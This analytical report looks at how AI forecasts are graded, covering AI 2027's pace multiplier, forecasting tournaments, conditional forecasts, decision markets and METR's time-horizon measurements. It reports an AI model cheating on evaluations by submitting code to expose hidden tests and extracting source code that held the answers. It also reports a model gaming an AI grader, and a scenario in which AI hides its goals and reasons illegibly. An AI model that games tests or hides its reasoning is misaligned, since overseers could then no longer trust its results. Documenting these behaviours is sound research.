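Cotra had said in January that friends who understood AI would judge tasks that were too expensive to test. In August, she relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer about the party was that an AI had probably organised one without anyone reporting it, while Sol's was that no AI had. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable also classed the four-minute video as done at first, but when she asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

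AI judges can search far more quickly than her friends could, and asking for examples corrected at least one mistake. But Fable helped score a list that included its own success at *Pokémon*. Some of Sol's answers came from a weaker setting because of a payment problem, so someone repeating the exercise might get different verdicts. AI verdicts may become less reliable if AI also produces the work being judged. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that the November version of Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that doesn't make it a reliable judge of ambiguous ones.

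### The letter and the spirit of a criterion

Forecasters who insist on precise tasks end up measuring what is easy to specify. Cotra acknowledged in August that she had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers, and a computer can check a proof much more easily than a wedding plan. Marcus also expects recent models to do best where answers can be verified. Rapid success on well-specified tasks therefore exaggerates how close AI is to handling the rest of people's work.

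Exact wording can also be too strict. A system that wrote 10,000 lines of code with one trivial bug would fail Marcus and Brundage's test, though few programmers could do better. People with a stake in the result may exploit such details. Alexander complains that forecasting sites are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Judges with broad discretion can ignore a trivial bug, but their decisions are harder to predict than the outcome of a written rule. The losing side can also accuse them of bias.

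A forecaster can reduce the conflict by stating a test's purpose next to its exact rule and publishing a verdict on each. Only the verdict on the rule should count toward the score. Cotra could then have recorded the mathematics paper as not done and added that AI had solved the sort of problem she had in mind. Her score would not have depended on what she remembered intending.

It also helps to ask the judges about borderline cases before any occur. For Cotra, one such case was a correct proof with an explanation that no journal would print. For Marcus and Brundage, it might be a major mathematical result that no Nobel committee could consider. Marcus and Brundage still have a year to appoint their judges and ask them about such cases.

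## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were separate questions, so a mistake about one did not affect the others. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a story in which each event leads to the next. They included dates and figures so that others could check the story, and in February 2026 two people from the project published grades for its first nine months.

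### A story with dated checkpoints

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to speed up its research, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but are unreliable, and coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems |
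| Early 2026 | AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China's government starts merging its companies' AI research |
| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30% in a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| March 2027 | An AI writes software better and far faster than the best programmers |
| End of 2027 | AI outperforms everyone at everything |

AI 2027's authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI speeds up AI research, and the authors thought this part could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than in the story.

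The title refers to the single year the authors considered most likely for AGI, which doesn't mean they thought AGI would probably arrive by then. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and all years through 2027 a total of 30%, and still expect AGI to arrive later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved to 2028. Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so the team saw about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

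### The forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo had used the same method for *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and continued to 2026. He predicted that companies would spend over $100 million on training a model and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips to China. He also predicted that models would write notes to themselves before answering, and would later work for long periods as agents. He made these predictions before ChatGPT existed, and all of them came true.

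He predicted the chip restrictions for 2024 and the first AI to play the board game Diplomacy well for 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political camps.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the 2021 essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo said his predictions about the factories were "insufficiently quantitative" for anyone to judge how wrong they were. He accepted that he had basically missed on propaganda, but added that it might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone realising. That is possible, since people who run fake accounts do not publish their results, but he did not name a measure of propaganda in 2021, so nobody can tell whether the prediction failed or came true unnoticed.

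In the essay, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later used its errors against him to produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from 2021. This comparison is a fair way to decide who forecast better, but it doesn't show whether a particular prediction came true. The essay's success is also less surprising than it looks, because readers would probably have forgotten it if it had failed.

### How the pace multiplier works

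In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario's timeline, rather than only marking each prediction right or wrong. They expressed this pace as a multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. The story's leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did so in October. Two months in the story took six in reality, which gives a multiplier of 2/6, or 0.33. Lifland later gave their own figure as 44%. The exact dates could explain the difference, because counting from the start of April to the end of June gives three months, and a multiplier of 3/6, or 0.5.

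Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events overall were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and used that figure to adjust its remaining dates. In the scenario, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which they call takeoff, runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, which matches the range they gave of late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

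| Measure | Prediction | What happened | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | No |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Yes |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October | No |
| Speed-up of research from AI | Growth from the early 2025 level | Reached only the level they had assumed for early 2025 | No |
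| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's | Probably not |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A rising curve | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace | Depends on the curve |

Progress at 65% of the story's pace is close to what Kokotajlo had expected. If the story puts the intelligence explosion in mid-2027 but he thought mid-2028 more realistic, he expected 27 months of story events to take 39 months, which is 69% of the story's pace. The 65% grade therefore reflects worse on the story's timeline than on his own forecast.

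### Choices that change the headline

Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 numerical predictions to combine, seven of them about computing power. They grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. The 15 individual results have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so grouping made the forecast look worse. They had a good reason to group the predictions, because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power and did not want computing power itself to dominate the average.

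Two reasonable ways of averaging the same predictions still give takeoff dates almost a year apart. By the same arithmetic as before, takeoff would begin in April 2028 at a pace of 58% and in May 2027 at a pace of 84%.

The authors published two results for coding tasks because the graph they shared in 2025 mistakenly showed a curve that their own model had not produced. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as on that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as on a central curve that the model did produce. The 1.04 figure better represents what the authors believed, while the 0.66 figure uses the curve that readers could see in 2025. If five groups of predictions counted equally, replacing 0.66 with 1.04 would raise the overall figure by 7 or 8 percentage points.

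The result for research speed-up depends on the starting point. After publishing the story, the authors decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Suppose they had expected AI to speed up research by 30% at the start of the year and 60% at the end, when the true figures were 10% and 35%. The speed-up would have grown by 25 points, close to the predicted 30. But measured from their original starting point of 30%, it would have covered only 5 of the 30 points, a pace of 17%. These figures are invented, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found the same pace in their grading. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this part of the grading was arguably too harsh. The 2025 estimate was still wrong, but the error was in the level of speed-up rather than how fast it grew.

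The SWE-bench prediction was less precise than it looks. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project forecast that "mid-2025 agents will score 85%" without specifying the software around the model or how many attempts it could make. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave the same model 80% and called the forecast "remarkably close". S.K., commenting on *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, cited a score of just over 67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4 with minimal software. The best model had scored about 72% when AI 2027 appeared, so the gain by mid-2025 was either 2.5 or 8 of the predicted 13 points, depending on which Opus 4.1 score is used.

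AI 2027 fixed the dates and values in April 2025, but not how to combine them. The authors explained the grouping, the averages and the four steps of their method along with the results. Nothing suggests that they chose the method to get a particular answer, and the alternatives they reported mostly gave higher figures. Readers would not have to trust them on this if they had written a page of rules in 2025.

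### Grades without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace, but some of these deserve little credit. For example, companies in the story write down rules for how their models should behave, which real companies were already doing in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that this was an easy prediction.

Other descriptions were too vague to grade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the authors had never said how often a model must be updated to count as "frequently" updated. Another reader objected to the verdict that the danger from biological weapons "seems on track". Lifland and Kokotajlo based it on the stricter safety levels that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that its new level was needed, which is weak support for the prediction.

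AI 2027 also predicted that by late 2025 AI in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it unclear whether this exception applied, because users had prompted only some of Grok's behaviour. They called the incident a "potential counterexample" but did not record it as a miss. Since the exception covers only what users encouraged, the rest of Grok's behaviour should count as a miss, or at least as half of one.

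The most important descriptions concern whether the AI has the goals its makers intended. In the story's late 2025, OpenBrain assures the government that its model is "aligned", meaning that it will refuse malicious requests. Anyone could check whether a real company had given such an assurance, but not whether the assurance was true. By April 2027, the company's safety team has a more advanced model whose good behaviour fits three explanations: it has the right goals, it will behave differently when circumstances change, or it is plotting and waiting for an opportunity. AI 2027 calls the team's check "inconclusive". The same problem makes Yudkowsky's theory hard to test, and grading the story's revenue figures does not solve it.

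AI 2027 names one observable sign that would make its authors more optimistic. In the story, AI switches from reasoning in English to using long lists of numbers that people cannot read. If the models that first automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people would notice bad goals much more easily, according to AI 2027. Researchers could check in 2027 whether models still reason in English, but it would be harder to establish whether that reasoning is honest.

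### The update of August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. At that pace, they expected an AI that can replace a company's programmers by mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at a pace of 60%.

We can't tell how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress, because the list of predictions also changed. Lifland and colleagues dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions because they were old. Dropping the poor SWE-bench result would raise the average, but dropping the computing predictions, which were mostly on schedule, might lower it. Old predictions are little help in measuring the current pace, but a second figure based on the original list would have made the two grades comparable.

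Lifland and colleagues made their biggest numerical error in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They raised this objection after seeing the result, but kept the bad grade. They also called the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because they had seen no sign that China was merging its AI projects. In the same chapter, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal staff. They doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI could yet protect themselves from their own AI agents, but added that the prediction might look more accurate if it covered only theft of the models.

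Kokotajlo was struck that three other methods gave almost the same date for automated coding as the AI 2027 scenario does when slowed to 75% of its pace. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

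As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no later grading. Several predictions come due at the end of December. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo's February post, the leading company should by then have $55 billion in annualised revenue and be worth $2.5 trillion, and AI should be making research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast. The prediction about coding tasks depends on the model. Their original model, run at the scenario's pace, implies that AI will complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks 80% of the time, while a newer model implies tasks that take about a year. METR's existing tasks are too short to measure either length reliably.

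The AI 2027 forecasters warned in February that they would probably still be unsure at the end of 2026 whether takeoff would begin in 2027. Because they said so beforehand, they can fairly treat an uneventful December as weak evidence. Their forecasts also moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier by August 2026, so they do revise them in response to disappointing results.

### Can the scenario be wrong?

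Grading with a multiplier counts almost any failed prediction as a delayed one. A measure that keeps growing will eventually reach the predicted value, and the multiplier will be some number above zero. In the third step of their method, Lifland and Kokotajlo ask whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they do not specify what that would look like.

The State of AI Report (2026) follows a stricter rule. It grades each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss after about a year, and holds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 edition graded this a miss, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Treating this as a one-year forecast that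 took four years would give a multiplier of about 25%.

Of the 69 forecasts that the report's authors have graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials earn half credit. The gap is much wider for the latest ten forecasts, which score 20% on the first measure and 45% on the second. The authors did best on what companies would do and worst on investment and geopolitics. Like Lifland and Kokotajlo, they grade their own forecasts, though they publish a reason for every verdict. They argue that their record is better than it looks because most of the events were unlikely, but they gave no probabilities, so nobody can check this by calculating a Brier score.

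The stricter rule loses information, since a valuation reached four months late gets the same grade as one never reached. But a forecaster can publish a multiplier and also record a miss. By the State of AI Report's standard, AI 2027 was right about revenue and wrong about SWE-bench and the valuation.

A single multiplier also assumes that every part of the scenario is progressing at the same pace. In 2025, revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while research speed-up was moving at 17% of the predicted pace. Part of that gap came from the mistaken starting point. But if the gap persisted, companies would be earning huge sums from AI that does little to accelerate research, which is not what the scenario describes. An average of 65% would hide this. The graders could agree in advance to abandon the single multiplier if the gap grew too large, for example if revenue moved at more than three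 times the pace of research speed-up for two years.

AI 2027's central claim is that automated coding leads to faster research, and faster research to superintelligence. In the scenario, research on algorithms goes four times as fast once AI does all the coding, and AI outperforms everyone at everything within a year. AI 2027 allows for this to go five times slower, so it would be wrong if people still beat AI at some tasks more than five years after a company had automated its coding. This prediction can be tested, but the result may not be known until well into the 2030s. An earlier test would be to measure research speed soon after coding is automated. If it had hardly increased, the scenario's explanation would be in doubt even if all its sales forecasts had been correct.

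Since August, the AI 2027 team has made its forecasts on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This gives the team another possible excuse if the events it predicted come late. It should say in advance which laws or pauses would break that condition.

*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an earlier essay that predicted AGI by 2027, grades three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Lifland and Kokotajlo could follow this model for descriptions such as "China Wakes Up".

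### Forecasts by 421 people

The AI Digest, a site about AI progress, ran a survey that helps show how hard 2025 was to predict. It asked 421 people, most with some experience in AI, to forecast end-of-year results. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, analysed the answers with help from the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
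| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

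Like AI 2027, these forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. They did much worse on revenue, where only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the correct value. A survey of this size makes it easier to tell one forecaster's bad luck from a surprise that almost everyone shared.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its rules during the year.

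Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people. They did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected such machines later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 are therefore little evidence for either view. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they take high scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. AI 2027 predicts that research will accelerate sharply once AI can do the coding, so results would start to favour one view over the other at that point.

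## Forecasts whose condition never occurs

The AI Futures Project now gives dates that apply only if nobody slows AI development. Such a forecast is conditional and gives the probability of one event if another, the condition, occurs. Conditional forecasts can link a distant catastrophe to something people will observe sooner, but nobody can check them if the condition never occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose studies Philip Tetlock has co-written, turned to them after a tournament on threats to humanity.

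### A tournament on threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They considered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

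By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
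| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group underestimated technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

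The organisers had hoped to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters held a particular view of the long-term risks, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views, so the resolved questions gave little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question has a named judge, but he decides what counts as AGI.

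### The search for informative early signs

In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. A concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One question was whether such abilities would appear. The concerned group said it would worry less if they did not, because AI would have improved for years without showing them. Both groups said beforehand what they would conclude, including if the abilities never appeared. However, the groups mostly preferred different questions.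 The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and harm done by AI.

Part of the dispute was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. No one alive today will be able to check that forecast, so earlier signs are more valuable.

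*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried to identify systematically the events that would change people's estimates of extinction risk from AI. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. Each person then named events that would change their estimate, typically at three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in that person's view. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

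Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much one can expect to learn from the answer. A question about a shocking event has a low value if the event will almost certainly not happen. The table gives this value, as a percentage of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, for the five best questions from the interviews and two popular questions from forecasting sites.

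| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning reach a set level by 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will developers have to disable an AI that seeks power by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
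| Will pathogens that could cause extinction be feasible by 2030? | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Who will win the Kurzweil–Kapor bet? | Forecasting site | 0.27% |
| Will governments restrict computing power? | Forecasting site | 0.13% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even so, the best question in the study would remove only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty. The superforecasters also made their estimates hastily, spending no more than a minute on each question.

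People may also change their minds less than they expect. The political experts Tetlock studied usually changed their views less than the rules of probability required. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check how much people actually change their minds when the first questions resolve in 2030.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the questions in pairs. Users estimate the risk of near-extinction both if a sign appears and if it does not. The series ends in July 2100. One forecast in each pair will never receive a score, because its condition will not occur.

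### The number that nobody scores

Suppose the signpost is a cyberattack by AI agents that blacks out a major city by 2028, and the outcome is a binding treaty on AI by 2030. A forecaster gives the blackout a probability of 0.4. She gives the treaty a probability of 0.7 if the blackout happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Her overall probability of a treaty is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Suppose there is no blackout and no treaty. Her forecast of a blackout gets a Brier score of 0.4² = 0.16, and her forecast of a treaty if there is no blackout gets 0.1² = 0.01. Her 0.7 forecast of a treaty if there is a blackout gets no score, because the blackout didn't happen. Another forecaster who gave 0.2 instead of 0.7 but matched her other two numbers would get the same scores.

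| What happens | Probability, by her numbers | Score for 0.7 | Score for the rival's 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout and treaty | 28% | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Blackout, no treaty | 12% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Treaty, no blackout | 6% | None | None |
| Neither | 54% | None | None |

The two forecasters disagree sharply about how governments respond to disasters, but by their own estimates there is a 60% chance they will never find out whose forecast was closer.

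Using the logarithmic score instead does not help. This score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. She gave 0.6 to no blackout, which scores 0.51, and then 0.9 to no treaty, which scores 0.11. The total is 0.62, the same as the score for the 0.54 she gave to the combined result. Her rival also gave the combined result 0.54, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1 and the result is no evidence for either.

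Scoring the overall forecasts of a treaty instead would not show whose conditional forecast was better. Her overall forecast was 0.34, for a Brier score of 0.12, while the rival's was 0.14, for a better score of 0.02. Both had given a treaty only a 10% chance without a blackout. The whole difference in scores comes from their forecasts of a treaty given a blackout, which were never tested because no blackout occurred.

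This gap matters more when a signpost is more informative. McCaslin and colleagues note that one of several ways to calculate the value of information is to compare expected Brier scores. Before she learns whether the blackout happened, the forecaster expects to score 0.224 on the treaty. Afterwards she expects to score 0.138 on average, which is 39% lower. That reduction depends on the difference between her two conditional forecasts, 0.7 and 0.1, and only one of them can ever be checked against a result.

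A forecaster who cannot influence the condition still has no reason to lie. If the condition never occurs, her answer doesn't affect her score, and if it does occur, an honest answer gives her the best expected score. But she has little reason to think hard about a condition with a 1% chance of occurring, and she can make dramatic claims about it at almost no risk.

### When a forecast affects its own condition

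The incentives get worse when someone will use the forecasts to make a decision. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which have a separate market for each option. The decision-maker compares the prices, chooses an option and cancels the markets for the others.

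*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she honestly raises A to 70%, the manager hires B, cancels the market for A and pays her nothing. If she also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A and she earns a reward for correcting A's forecast. She loses no money by lying about B, because the market for B is then cancelled, but the manager has hired the worse developer.

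The manager can solve this by choosing partly at random. Suppose he hires the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other developer with probability 0.1, then divides each reward by the probability of the hire he made. With rewards based on the Brier score, correcting A from 60% to 70% earns the expert (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 on average. The manager will hire A only a tenth of the time, but he then pays ten times as much, so the expected reward stays at 0.01. Pushing B from 80% down to 65% now costs her (0.8 − 0.65)² = 0.0225 on average, which is more than she gains from A, so she earns more by reporting honestly.

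Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest forecasting the uniquely best strategy only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the reason, which is that each decision produces evidence only about the chosen option. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) showed how to create the same incentive with ordinary contracts. For example, a contract on an option with a 10% chance of being chosen would pay $10 instead of $1 if the manager chose that option and the event happened.

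Random choice means that the manager sometimes has to hire the worse developer, and that rewards are multiplied by a thousand when an option with a one-in-a-thousand chance is chosen. The proof also assumes that experts care only about their expected reward, not about who gets the job.

Governments deciding whether to pause AI could not satisfy these requirements. They would have to leave the decision partly to a lottery, and most people with an informed opinion care a great deal about the result. No scoring system can therefore guarantee honest forecasts about the policy a government rejects, though forecasters may still be honest for other reasons.

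### Dates that assume no slowdown

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each forecast when an AI would be able to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's April median as mid-2028.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also admitted a clear failure. By their reading of METR's figures, AI progress was 1.7 times as fast, and in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

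The August dates assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, a condition that had arguably already failed. OpenAI paused some training that month and again in September, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. But OpenAI did not stop for long. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) mentions that the company released two new models in November. Whether the November condition still holds depends on what "substantial" means. If no such AI exists by the end of 2027, the November forecasters could blame the pauses, and critics could reply that a few weeks cannot explain the delay.

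Lifland and colleagues also want their condition to fail, since they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. If their forecast helps bring about a long pause, nobody will learn whether it was right. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of the same milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A long pause would leave his disagreement with them unresolved, like the one between 0.7 and 0.2.

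The forecast would be more robust if it counted only months of unrestricted development. It appeared just under 14 months before its deadline, the end of 2027. Excluding a six-week pause from the count would move that deadline to mid-February 2028. Critics could then score the forecast despite short pauses, but not if a pause were permanent.

### An expert median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

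The headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the condition. The chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%, but the two medians may come from different people, so this is an approximation. Agreement must therefore become more likely than not only after 2050.

The condition also makes the date hard to score. If most of the panel agrees in 2035, the median was too late. If most still have not agreed by 2051, the forecast may have been too early or may not count. Nobody can tell which until they agree or the century ends. Critics who think the experts' date is too late could therefore be proved right within a few years, but those who think it is too early may have to wait until 2100.

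The panel would be easier to score if it also gave the unconditional probability of agreement by 2030, 2040 and 2050. The institute could then score an answer on each date, if it kept the panel going.

### METR's time horizon

The remaining example is a poll in which METR's staff forecast future measurements of AI. Their forecasts count only if a comparable measurement exists. The best measurement at the time of the poll was METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

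That figure is a 50% time horizon. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long each task takes them. An AI then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

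The time horizon figure is less exact than it looks. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time was more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

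The method had a bigger problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the estimate depended on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model submitted code to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer.

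| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimated horizon depends heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the 70% rate would suggest a horizon above 20 hours. In METR's actual evaluation, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several long tasks, so the interval for that estimate is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of its three estimates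 robust.

The tasks also limit how long a horizon METR can measure. In May 2026, METR said it considered values above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks at the time, because too few were long enough. This biases the staff poll against employees who expected fast progress, because their forecasts can be proved wrong but not right. Suppose one employee predicted a horizon of 40 hours and another predicted 8. If the true value is 8, METR can measure it and the second employee wins. If it is 40, METR cannot measure it reliably, so the condition fails and nobody wins.

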